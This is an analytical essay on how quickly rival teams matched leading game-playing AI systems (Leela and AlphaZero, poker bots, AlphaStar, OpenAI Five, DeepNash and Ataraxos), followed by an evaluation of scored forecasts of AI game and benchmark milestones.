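On 9 July 2018, while Leela was still losing to the best engines, Metaculus opened question 1040, *When will Leela Zero or some other self-learning chess engine win...* (2018), on when a self-learning engine would become computer chess champion. Ninety-one people made forecasts.

The title was less precise than the text below it. Leela Zero was strictly the name of the Go program, and the "world computer chess title" that it mentioned could have meant the World Computer Chess Championship, a separate event in which Leela also played that July. The text named TCEC, although it expanded the abbreviation as "Top Computer Engine Championship". It set these conditions for a positive resolution:

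- Leela or another self-learning engine "along the lines of Alpha Zero" had to win the championship.
- The winner had to have learned almost entirely through self-play, which meant that it must have had an Elo rating below 1000 when training began.
- If no such engine won by 1 June 2022, the question would resolve as "never".

The 1000-point condition excluded engines that had a lot of chess knowledge built in before training. Leela met it easily because it had started with random moves. AllieStein, which finished ahead of Leela in the autumn of 2019, probably would not have met it, because its developers had trained it on existing games. Stockfish with NNUE would also have failed, because it combined its network with a search that people had been refining for years. That approach has won every TCEC title since October 2020.

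Because of the rule about 2022, a forecaster who was certain that a self-learning engine would win in 2023 should have put all the probability on "never". As an example of how "never" could come about, Metaculus suggested that the top engines might have enough built-in structure to play above 1000 before any self-play, so that none of them qualified.

Leela had won the title by 28 May 2019, 323 days after the question opened. Metaculus resolved the question on 6 June, with three years left before the deadline.

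### How the forecast can be scored

The text of the question page doesn't give the crowd's median or range on any date, so we can't score the forecast from it. Metaculus may still have the history. The page lists 11 July 2018, two days after the question opened, as its "spot scoring time", so that day's forecast would be the natural one to check first.

Simple forecasts can still provide a benchmark for the crowd's score. Suppose someone with no relevant knowledge gave "never" a 20% chance and spread the other 80% evenly from the opening date to 1 June 2022. Given Leela's win after 323 days, and counting error only up to the deadline, this forecast's CRPS is about 0.89 years. Spreading the full 100% over the same period gives 0.62 years. Lower is better, so a crowd forecast that scored 0.7 would beat the first forecast but not the second.

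Public information also allowed a more specific forecast. Leela had played 8.2 million training games in about two months, and AlphaZero had needed 44 million. At the same pace, Leela would reach 44 million in mid-January 2019. The next TCEC final to finish after that was in February, and Leela lost it by one point. A forecaster who predicted that Leela would catch up at that final would have been three to four months early, for a CRPS of about 0.3 years.

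This method deserves only limited credit, since it is easy to pick a successful calculation afterward. It relied on the assumptions that games played by Leela's small network were worth as much as AlphaZero's and that volunteers would keep contributing at the same rate. When Albert Silver asked how long the project would need, Linscott expected that it might take more games than AlphaZero had.

The tournament calendar added some luck. A title can change hands only at the end of a season, so a good forecast would have placed most of its probability around a few dates each year. If Leela had won one of the ten games it lost in the February final, the question would have resolved more than three months earlier. One more win would have been almost no evidence about Leela's rate of progress, but it would have changed every forecaster's score.

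### Had Leela caught up with AlphaZero?

AlphaZero never entered TCEC. Leela's title showed that it could beat the active competitors, but not that it had matched AlphaZero, which had already beaten Stockfish and then stopped playing. The Metaculus question did not imply that it had, and its resolution date does not show when volunteers caught up with DeepMind.

Stockfish is the obvious common opponent for an indirect comparison. AlphaZero's results against the development version of January 2018 were, in Pete's account, virtually identical to those against Stockfish 8, which suggests a lead of about 52 points. Leela's lead over the Stockfish of May 2019 was about 24. Stockfish had improved in between. If it gained 62 points a year, the rate at which the top of the Swedish rating list rose in those years, it would have gained about 85 points. That would put Leela ahead of AlphaZero:

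24 + 85 − 52 = 57 points

The 85 points are the least certain part of this calculation. Stockfish 8 was about a year older than the January 2018 version, so at 62 points a year, AlphaZero's 52-point lead over Stockfish 8 should have disappeared against the newer version. Instead, it hardly changed. Improvements that help Stockfish against similar engines may help much less against an engine like AlphaZero. If Stockfish's progress up to May 2019 was worth less than 28 points against such an engine, AlphaZero was still ahead when Leela won the title.

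The matches differed in other ways too. AlphaZero's developers organised the games that gave it a 52-point lead, while Leela had to play from TCEC's set openings. Silver and colleagues found that those openings led to more losses for both sides. Leela's 24-point lead has a margin of error of about 31 points either way because the final had only 100 games.

In January 2021, chess programmers and enthusiasts compared Leela with AlphaZero in *Alpha Zero vs Stockfish (8) vs Leela Zero (Lc0)*, a forum thread started by supersharp77. One poster said that Leela had passed AlphaZero "long, long ago". M ANSARI agreed that Leela would be stronger on equal hardware, arguing that AlphaZero's published games contained the kind of tactical mistakes that Leela used to make. Dann Corbit thought that nobody could test DeepMind's claims without a large rack of TPUs. DeepMind had by then published code for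 a version of AlphaZero, but one poster said that the code left out training details and produced only a weak player.

A useful comparison would need much less than retraining AlphaZero, which is what Corbit's remark was about. In a 2019 post quoted in the same thread, h1a8 suggested that someone run Leela against Stockfish 8 under the conditions of AlphaZero's match, on hardware comparable to four TPUs. Leela and AlphaZero would then have faced the same opponent, so nobody would need to estimate how much Stockfish had improved. Apart from differences in hardware, 1,000 games at the longer time limit would measure the difference in strength between Leela and AlphaZero to within about 12 points. None of the posters reported playing such a match.

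Rivals had very likely passed AlphaZero's published level by July 2021, about three and a half years after its announcement. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11, a larger gap than AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 in either of their matches. By July 2021, Stockfish 14 was at least 400 points above Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016. These gains come largely from Stockfish's own tests and would probably be smaller against AlphaZero, but they would have to be much smaller for AlphaZero to still be ahead. It is plausible but unproven that Leela caught up earlier, within the 18 months between AlphaZero's announcement and Leela's TCEC title.

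## Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego: leaders that rivals could not play

AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero never played each other, but both played Stockfish, so a rough comparison is possible. In poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Stratego, there is often less evidence for a comparison. The leading teams kept their programs private or retired them after a few matches, so later teams had to test theirs against copies, public substitutes or human players. Any lag in direct play is then permanently censored, because no follower can show that it beats the leader.

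### Poker

Most poker research concerns heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player holds two private cards, five shared cards are dealt face up in stages, and players can bet up to all their chips. Researchers measure strength in winnings per hand rather than Elo points. The usual unit is the mbb, a thousandth of the big blind, which is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb per hand a sizable margin, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand.

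In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb per hand. DeepStack, a program from universities in Canada and the Czech Republic, won 492 mbb per hand against 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, in a study that ended on 12 December 2016 (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, *DeepStack*, 2017). Libratus, a Carnegie Mellon program, beat four specialists in the two-player game in a match that ended on 30 January 2017.

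Moravčík and colleagues describe Libratus's method as similar to theirs but independently developed, so the two teams were working in parallel and the seven weeks between these results are not a catch-up time. The results also don't show which program was stronger, because DeepStack never played the specialists Libratus faced. DeepStack's opponents were self-described professionals from 17 countries, only 11 of whom completed the planned 3,000 hands. The best of those 11 lost an estimated 70 mbb per hand, with a margin of error of 119, so DeepStack's lead over the strongest players may have been much smaller than 492.

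Libratus's developers introduced Pluribus in 2019, and it beat professionals at six-player poker. Results from two-player poker are weak evidence of how far rivals were behind it.

#### Slumbot as a common opponent

Later teams needed an opponent they could play, and many chose Slumbot, a program by Eric Jackson that won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018. Jackson gave other researchers' programs a public interface to it in 2021, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Slumbot looks up its moves in a strategy that Jackson computed in advance for a simplified version of the game, while DeepStack worked out a new strategy at every decision.

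*OpenHoldem* (2020) reports results for four programs against Slumbot, including one modelled on DeepStack. *DecisionHoldem* (2022) and *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) each report results for one more. GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, played its own program against Slumbot in 2022.

| Program | Year | Winnings from Slumbot, mbb per hand |
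|---|---|---|
| OpenHoldem, hand-written rules | 2020 | 57 |
| OpenHoldem, strategy computed in advance | 2020 | −20 |
| OpenHoldem, modelled on DeepStack | 2020 | 103 |
| OpenHoldem, reinforcement learning | 2020 | 111 |
| DecisionHoldem | 2022 | over 730 |
| GTO Wizard AI | 2022 | 194 ± 41 |
| MMPO, from the paper on mixtures of Gaussians | 2026 | 13.5 ± 36.7 |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the systems, or for placing DeepStack among them through OpenHoldem's imitation of it. Doing so would give GTO Wizard AI an unsupported lead of 91 mbb per hand over DeepStack, and DecisionHoldem one of more than 600.

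Poker results are hard to interpret partly because of luck. MMPO played 900,000 hands against Slumbot, and the result still doesn't show which is better. If MMPO's ±36.7 mbb per hand is a 95% margin, a match of 20,000 hands, about the length of DecisionHoldem's, has a margin of roughly 250. DecisionHoldem's developers also reported winning more than 700 mbb per hand from another replica of DeepStack, but in only about 2,000 hands. By the same calculation, the margin for that match is about 780, so the win is not statistically significant.

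Very short matches can produce implausible rankings. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) includes 100-hand matches between language models and Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, won about 1,500 mbb per hand, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 lost about 700. Each result has a margin of error of about 3,500, so the matches provide almost no evidence about which model plays better.

A technique called AIVAT removes much of this noise. It estimates how much the players' prospects changed with each dealt card and each random choice by a player whose strategy is known, then subtracts those changes from the result. The changes average zero in the long run, so subtracting them doesn't bias the estimate. In DeepStack's matches, AIVAT reduced the margin of error from 220 to 40 mbb per hand.

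Even without luck, winnings against one opponent would be a poor measure of strength. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, is using an equilibrium strategy and can't lose on average to anyone. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player only breaks even on average, while one who always plays paper wins every round. Ranking players by their winnings against the rock player would put the paper player first, although anyone who notices that player's pattern can win with scissors.

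Poker programs show the same effect. Moravčík and colleagues give the example of Slumbot and a rival, Act1, which finished within 20 mbb per hand of each other when they played. An algorithm that searched for weaknesses could win at least 4,020 mbb per hand from the 2016 version of Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, but it found no way to win from DeepStack. Both competition programs were thus far easier to exploit than DeepStack, which could not be seen from the match between Slumbot and Act1.

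DecisionHoldem probably won by 730 because of Slumbot's weaknesses. Slumbot would have lost hardly any more by folding every hand, which suggests that DecisionHoldem was exploiting a specific flaw. GTO Wizard AI aims for an equilibrium strategy and doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it could be the stronger program despite beating Slumbot by much less.

A loss to Slumbot is more informative than a win. An equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average when the players alternate positions, so a program that clearly loses to Slumbot is not close to equilibrium. A win shows only that the program can take advantage of Slumbot's mistakes, which even OpenHoldem's hand-written rules did.

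Since March 2026, researchers have also been able to test programs against GTO Wizard AI, a more demanding opponent, through a public interface that includes AIVAT. The language models that Provost and colleagues tested are clearly still behind it. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand, while GPT-4 lost 1,362. None of these results measures how far any program is from Libratus or DeepStack. Provost and colleagues claim that GTO Wizard AI is the strongest program, but they base this on its match with Slumbot.

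### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind announced in January 2019 that its AI system AlphaStar had beaten professionals. Later that year AlphaStar reached grandmaster, the top league on the online ladder, with each of the game's three races. DeepMind described its methods but did not release the trained agents.

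AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. It then trained in a league of agents, some of which learned to beat particular opponents and so exposed their weaknesses.

Tencent, a later follower, started far behind DeepMind. *TStarBots* (2018), published four months before DeepMind's announcement, describes a program that won over 90% of its games against the game's built-in opponents at nine of the ten difficulty levels, and over 70% at the hardest. The program played on a single map, and both sides were always Zerg, one of the game's three races.

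Its successor, TStarBot-X, appeared in November 2020. The developers first tried to follow AlphaStar's league design, but their system generated training data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and consumed it at 1/30. *TStarBot-X* (2020) reports that the agents kept improving, but that their strength and the variety of their strategies remained significantly limited. The team had to change the method to make progress. In Go, Facebook succeeded by copying DeepMind's method almost exactly, but it had 2,000 GPUs. Access to AlphaStar's published method was therefore not enough for a smaller project to catch up.

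The gap was larger for agents trained with even less computing. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) describes agents that took several days to train and could compete with only some of the built-in opponents, again on one map.

Three other projects claimed much stronger results. SCC's developers reported in December 2020 that it had beaten professionals in a live event after training with far less computation than AlphaStar. DI-star, an open-source project, aimed at grandmaster level in games of Zerg against Zerg. ROA-Star's developers changed the league so that its agents were better at finding weaknesses, and in 2023 they claimed superhuman play with far fewer resources than AlphaStar had used.

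If SCC's result holds up, the lag for beating professionals was about two years. A lag to AlphaStar's full level is harder to establish. Three races make six pairings, and a program that plays only Zerg against Zerg covers one of them. It might be better than AlphaStar in that pairing but unable to play the other five. The publisher also changes the rules and maps, so professionals in 2023 were playing a slightly different game from AlphaStar's opponents in 2019. A few games against different professionals under different rules can't show which program would beat the other.

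### Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and every player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, two games to none on 13 April 2019. The public could play against it from 18 to 21 April. Berner, Brockman and colleagues reported in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games.

That percentage counts 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had properly begun. Without them, Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so excluding them hardly changes the result. The restrictions on the game matter more. Five played with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without certain items that let a player control several units at once. Twenty-nine teams beat it, although they had only four days to look for weaknesses.

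The best-documented successor is Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch after the match with OG, using the final version of its code and about a fifth of the computation used for Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against Five, which corresponds to a lead of at least 675 Elo points. The paper gives Rerun's training dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, but also says that training took two months. Rerun therefore passed Five's level about two or three months after the match, depending on which is right.

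Rerun doesn't count as a follower because its developers already had the training code, settings and lessons from ten months' work. The short delay shows how quickly OpenAI could repeat its own result, but an outside team would have had to redo most of that work. The 98% win rate also comes from games between two closely related agents, a kind of result that exaggerated progress in Go. Rerun might not have outperformed Five by as much against human teams.

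No outside team is known to have matched OpenAI Five. If none has, the lag is now more than seven years, but that is poor evidence of how hard the task was, because a lag measures difficulty only if someone is trying to catch up. TStarBot-X's early trouble with AlphaStar's league is evidence of a barrier, because a capable team tried and described what went wrong. No attempt at Dota 2 is as well known.

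Other teams had good reasons not to build a rival to OpenAI Five. OpenAI had already beaten the world champions, so a second team would have received less attention for doing the same. It also could not have tested its system against Five after Five's four public days. Dota 2 also keeps changing. OpenAI had to adapt Five to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG, and altered the agent more than twenty times during training. Even if a rival had used the 2019 version, it could not have known whether it had caught up without playing Five.

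Cost was also a barrier. OpenAI used as many as 1,536 GPUs to update Five's network, plus other machines to play the games. Most universities could not have afforded this, though the largest technology companies could. Cost is less of an obstacle today, at least for simpler games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a superhuman program for a small real-time strategy game that took seven days to train on four GPUs.

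A rival team could also have earned recognition in Dota 2 by pursuing a harder goal, superhuman play with all 117 heroes, which nobody had shown. The lack of any prominent attempt suggests that researchers had turned to other problems, although the expected cost probably discouraged some teams.

### Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible pairs of private cards in Texas hold'em. Methods that work in poker track every hand the opponent might hold, which is impossible in Stratego because there are so many arrangements.

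DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching ahead at all. It learned from self-play, with a change to prevent the cycles in which each new strategy merely beats the last one:

1. Choose a reference strategy and penalise the program for departing from it.
2. Train by self-play until the strategy settles down.
3. Make the settled strategy the new reference and repeat.

In simple games, this procedure provably approaches an equilibrium. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) tested DeepNash in April 2022 on Gravon, a website for playing board games. It won 42 of 50 ranked games and placed third in the site's rankings.

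The follower, Ataraxos, came from four American universities. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most successful Stratego player ever. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer had three weeks, was paid for every win or draw, and was assured that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

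Ataraxos also learned from self-play, but it does search. A second neural network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be. The program plays out each possible move under many of these predictions, then shifts its strategy toward the moves that did best.

Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs and offered to build whatever it required. DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The two programs did face some of the same opponents.

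| Opponents | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Five older programs | Won 99.1% of 4,000 games | Won 98.2% of 500 games |
| Players at the World Championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
| Pim Niemeijer | Lost to him in 2023 | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

The older programs are too weak to show whether DeepNash or Ataraxos is stronger, though the results against them alone slightly favour DeepNash. The games against humans clearly favour Ataraxos, which won 38–2 at its championship, while DeepNash won 19–9 at another. If the players at the two championships were equally strong, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the players were different, and anyone attending could take part, so the size of the gap between the programs is uncertain.

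DeepNash was first tested on Gravon, which Perolat and colleagues called by far the largest online platform for Stratego and said attracted some of the strongest players. Sokota and colleagues reply that most players had left by 2022, that Gravon's final ranking for that year listed only 25, and that DeepNash's opponents were far from the top level. They have an interest in making the earlier program look weaker, but DeepNash's nine losses at the World Championship support their account. DeepNash's third place on Gravon therefore reflected a lower level of play than the rank suggests, and Ataraxos surpassed that level.

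Ataraxos was also far cheaper to train. Sokota and colleagues estimated that its training cost less than $8,000 and DeepNash's cost $3 million to $4.5 million, both at 2025 prices. The DeepNash estimate is rough because it relies on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long the training took. Cheaper hardware can't fully explain the difference, since Ataraxos needed about 160 million games of self-play and DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion.

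The Ataraxos team finished the series against Niemeijer before it showed the system at the World Championship on 1 August 2025, so the lag behind DeepNash was at most about three years and four months. Later systems will be easier to compare with Ataraxos, because the team has published its code.

The table gives the best available figure for each of the six leaders. A lag marked "at most" could be shorter, because the follower or another program may have reached the level earlier.

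| Leader | Date of result | First credible follower | Lag or lower bound | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (poker) | December 2016 | OpenHoldem's program modelled on DeepStack, December 2020 | At most 4 years, if it is as strong as the original | Win over Slumbot, with no match against DeepStack |
| Libratus (poker) | January 2017 | None established | Unknown | No shared opponent |
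| Pluribus (six-player poker) | 2019 | None established | Unknown | No shared opponent |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | January 2019 | SCC, December 2020 | At most 2 years for beating professionals; unknown for AlphaStar's full level | Developers' report of games against professionals |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | April 2019 | None known from another team | More than 7 years, if there is none | Absence of a known rival |
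| DeepNash (Stratego) | April 2022 | Ataraxos, by August 2025 | At most 3 years 4 months | Indirect, through human opponents |

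## Forecasts of game and benchmark milestones that were scored

Metaculus question 1040 was about when one kind of chess engine would overtake the others. Few scored forecasts about AI are so closely related to catch-up. Most predict when a program from any team will beat the best humans or reach a certain benchmark score, so they are about the leader.

They can still teach something about followers. A follower trying to match the leader's old level also faces a fixed target, so errors in dating milestones are a guide to errors in dating that kind of catch-up. Parity is different because it depends on the gap between two programs. Suppose that forecasts of the leader's level and the follower's level each have a standard error σ, and that the two errors have a correlation ρ. Then

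standard error of the forecast gap = σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

If the errors in forecasting the two programs' levels are unrelated, the error in the gap is about 1.4 times the error in either level (σ). If cheaper chips or published methods usually improve both programs together, the correlation between the errors (ρ) might be 0.9, which would reduce the error in the gap to 0.45σ. Scored milestones can be used to estimate σ roughly, but not ρ.

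### Go before AlphaGo

Several people had estimated when a program would beat the best Go players. In *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu expected a champion-level machine in about ten years. In 2011 Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and projected that programs would overtake the best players in four years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, guessed that it would take ten years. That same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that programs were gaining about one amateur rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. Michael Bowling, who had developed a program that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

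| Forecaster | Basis | Predicted year | Error, taking March 2016 as the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, 2007 | Judgement | About 2017 | 1 year too late |
| Yamashita, 2011 | Trend | 2015 | 1 year too early |
| Coulom, 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Trend | About 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling, 2015 | Judgement | 2020 at the latest | None, but he named only a limit |

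If clearly superhuman play dates from 2017, as Grace argued, Yamashita was two years early and Hsu was exactly right.

Yamashita's success is weak evidence for extrapolation, because Bostrom used the same approach with three more years of data and did much worse. Brundage points out that the trend slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the calculation in 2015. Yamashita and Bostrom both extrapolated from what small teams had achieved on modest machines. The data behind such trends were also inconsistent. For example, *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, combines a 2014 event on two-core laptops with AlphaGo's 2015 match on 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs.

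A conditional forecast did better. According to Brundage, game-AI experts at a gathering around 2015 generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort. Brundage also complained that people who called AlphaGo a shock to experts chose their experts selectively. Bowling's remark may also have been chosen selectively, since Brundage reported it only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui.

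#### The crowds

Metaculus opened the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) to forecasters on 22 December 2015. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui, but DeepMind had not announced it, and the match could not count because it took place in 2015. By 1 March 2016, the crowd forecast, from 131 forecasters, had reached 90%. The crowd's baseline score was nevertheless −4.4, slightly worse than that of a constant 50% forecast.

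Metaculus calculates that score as 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, and averages it over the time the question is open. If the crowd moved to 90% as soon as DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result on 27 January, its earlier forecasts must have averaged roughly 27%, which means it used the news well but had not anticipated it.

The day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began, the crowds on Metaculus and on another forecasting website, Good Judgment Open, both gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, which earns a Brier score of 0.12. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) lists a final forecast of 98% from 571 participants, but the question closed on 12 March, when AlphaGo had already won two games. Scoring that final forecast would make the crowd look much better at predicting the match than it was.

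After those two games, the Metaculus crowd gave Lee Sedol a 25% chance of defeating AlphaGo in any of the three remaining games. Lee won the fourth game, so the crowd's forecast scored 0.56.

On the eve of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Brundage extrapolated DeepMind's hardware tests from two seconds per move to about five minutes. He estimated AlphaGo's rating at around 3500, close to Lee's, before allowing for any improvement in the software. He concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning, but he gave no probability, so that forecast can't be scored. AlphaGo's rating for the match turned out to be 3739.

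### Atari and one forecaster's record

Atari 2600 video games became a common test for programs that learn by trial and error. The usual set has 57 games. Researchers rescale the program's score in each game so that random play counts as 0% and a professional game tester as 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

If random play earns 200 points and the tester 1,200, a program with 5,200 points scores 500%. Results are usually reported as the median across games, because a few very high scores can dominate the mean. With 57 games, a median of 300% means that the program scored at least 300% in 29 of them, but it could still be worse than the tester in the other 28. The program learns each game separately, but its developers must use the same settings for all of them.

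The tester was not an especially strong player. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020) reports finding higher human scores online for some games and notes that the tester practised each game for about two hours.

In May 2016, Brundage extrapolated by eye from earlier Atari results and predicted a median score of 190–250% by the end of the year. The following January, he judged the forecast about right because two new DeepMind papers had results near the bottom and top of that range. But in a later review, he put the best 2016 median at about 150% with the same settings for every game and about 250% with settings tuned to each game. Under the rule he used for 2017, his 2016 forecast was too high.

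He then published forecasts for 2017 and graded them a year later. The squared errors in the last column make up his Brier score.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |
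| Over 120% on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Mean and median over 120% on DeepMind's Labyrinth tasks | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A "really impressive" result in transferring skills between tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| One of the top three StarCraft bots uses deep learning | 60% | False | 0.36 |
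| An Atari program matches the older A3C with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

*Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22. The eleven squared errors in the table add up to 2.32, which gives 0.21. The difference comes from a twelfth forecast, which gave a 60% chance that two particular techniques would contribute to the breakthrough in transferring skills. Brundage says he left it out because the breakthrough never came, but his published calculation still includes its squared error of 0.36, which gives 2.68/12, or 0.22.

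Brundage described his result as barely better than chance, which is a little harsh because most of his confidences were only 60–70%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same confidences would score 0.19 on average. Given those confidences, about 7.75 of his 11 forecasts should have been correct, and seven were. Eleven forecasts are too few to show that he was well calibrated, especially since the two median Atari ranges overlap, so much of the same success is counted twice.

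#### How much depended on the grading

Brundage asked outside experts about several outcomes, and some were close. One training run had scored well over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge before 2017, but other runs had not reproduced it, so he counted the forecast as false. The best StarCraft bot that used deep learning finished fourth, one place too low for the forecast to come true. On Labyrinth, Brundage removed two tasks that an earlier paper had not used, leaving a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5%.

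The data-efficiency forecast was harder to settle because the A3C paper did not clearly report how much game play its program had used. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher, first assumed 320 million frames. On that assumption, a 2017 program called Rainbow needed about 7–8% as much data as A3C, which would have made the forecast false. He then compared two other papers, estimated that A3C had used about a billion frames, and changed his answer to true.

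More importantly, Bellemare thought all three forecasts of Atari scores would be false if programs were compared on equal computing power. The forecasts of median scores came true because of Ape-X, which reached 434%. Ape-X ran many copies of the player in parallel and sent their most useful experiences to one central learner, so it used far more computing power and game play than earlier programs. The best median Brundage knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was Rainbow's 223%. Counting all three forecasts as false raises the Brier score to 0.30, worse than forecasting 50% every time.

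Brundage's forecasts set no condition about computing, so he could fairly count them as true. But Bellemare's reservation weakens Brundage's conclusion that his extrapolations had done better than forecasts based on a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field was, since that conclusion rests mainly on those three Atari forecasts. The difference between 434% and 223% also means that a team with an ordinary budget could have appeared far behind the leader even with comparable methods.

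All four of Brundage's incorrect forecasts overestimated progress. He cautioned that many of his forecasts had no upper limit, so they could be wrong only by overestimating progress.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 machine-learning researchers when each of 32 specific tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Each researcher answered only a random selection of questions, so the medians for single tasks come from few people. For example, Grace counted 19 and 20 answers to the two versions of one Atari question.

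A review in February 2023 compared the medians with public results. To allow for the extra year in the definition, it used the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey. By its count, laboratories had done ten of the tasks, while the researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

The survey included these game tasks:

| Task | Years to 10% / 50% / 90% chance | Done by February 2023? |
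|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1 / 3 / 5.5 | Yes |
| Beat humans at Angry Birds | 2 / 4 / 6 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2 / 5 / 10 | No |
| Play Atari games well after 20 minutes' training | 2 / 5 / 10 | No |
| Beat the best Go players after far less practice than AlphaGo | 3.5 / 8.5 / 19.5 | No |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5 / 10 / 15 | No |
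| Win any randomly chosen computer game | 5 / 10 / 15 | No |
| Explain its own play concisely | 5 / 10 / 15 | Yes |

Linear interpolation between the researchers' stated probabilities gives about three expected successes among the seven tasks that involve playing games, but the review counted only one. For the other 25 tasks, the same method gives about six, and the review counted nine, many of them in language and coding. The totals agree only because the researchers' excessive optimism about games offset their excessive pessimism about language.

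The missed forecasts for games partly reflect a lack of effort. Angry Birds is probably within reach of a large laboratory, but apparently none made a serious attempt. The researchers had forecast what laboratories could do, but the review had evidence only of what laboratories had done in public. The lack of a known rival to OpenAI Five is ambiguous for the same reason.

The grading of the Atari task is also debatable. Forecasters had given AI a 10% chance of being able to play every Atari game by 2021. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on all 57 standard games. Researchers had chosen most of these at random from a longer list, so Grace thought it more likely than not that playing every game was feasible. The 2023 review counted the task as not done. Accepting Grace's view would raise the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. The reviewer had already changed the verdict on explaining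 game play, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

Even the original 0.21 is a modest result, because giving every task a 31% chance would have scored the same. That would have required knowing that ten of the 32 tasks would be done, which no one knew in 2016. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks would come first, because randomly exchanging their forecasts between tasks worsens the average score to about 0.27. Their overall timing was also reasonable, since making every forecast 1.5 times as long worsens the score to 0.26, and dividing every one by 1.5 worsens it to 0.29.

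### The Metaculus AI tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. The 111 questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

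To look for bias, Prieto calculated how much probability the crowd had placed below each actual result. If the crowd was unbiased, these percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The results for all 69 questions together were consistent with an even spread. But when he separated the questions by type, the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and research papers. It had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that difference could be due to chance.

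The bias on benchmarks matters most for forecasts of catch-up. If the same crowd forecast when a follower would reach the leader's present score, its date would tend to be too late. Its forecast of when the two would be level could still be right if it underestimated both systems' progress equally.

Prieto measured accuracy with a version of the logarithmic score that gives 0 to a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. The crowd averaged 0.70, and about 70% of its forecasts scored above 0. The average for all such numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. The tournament questions may have been harder, or the forecasters may have put less work into them. When the crowd was too optimistic, it often missed badly. The result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th percentiles.

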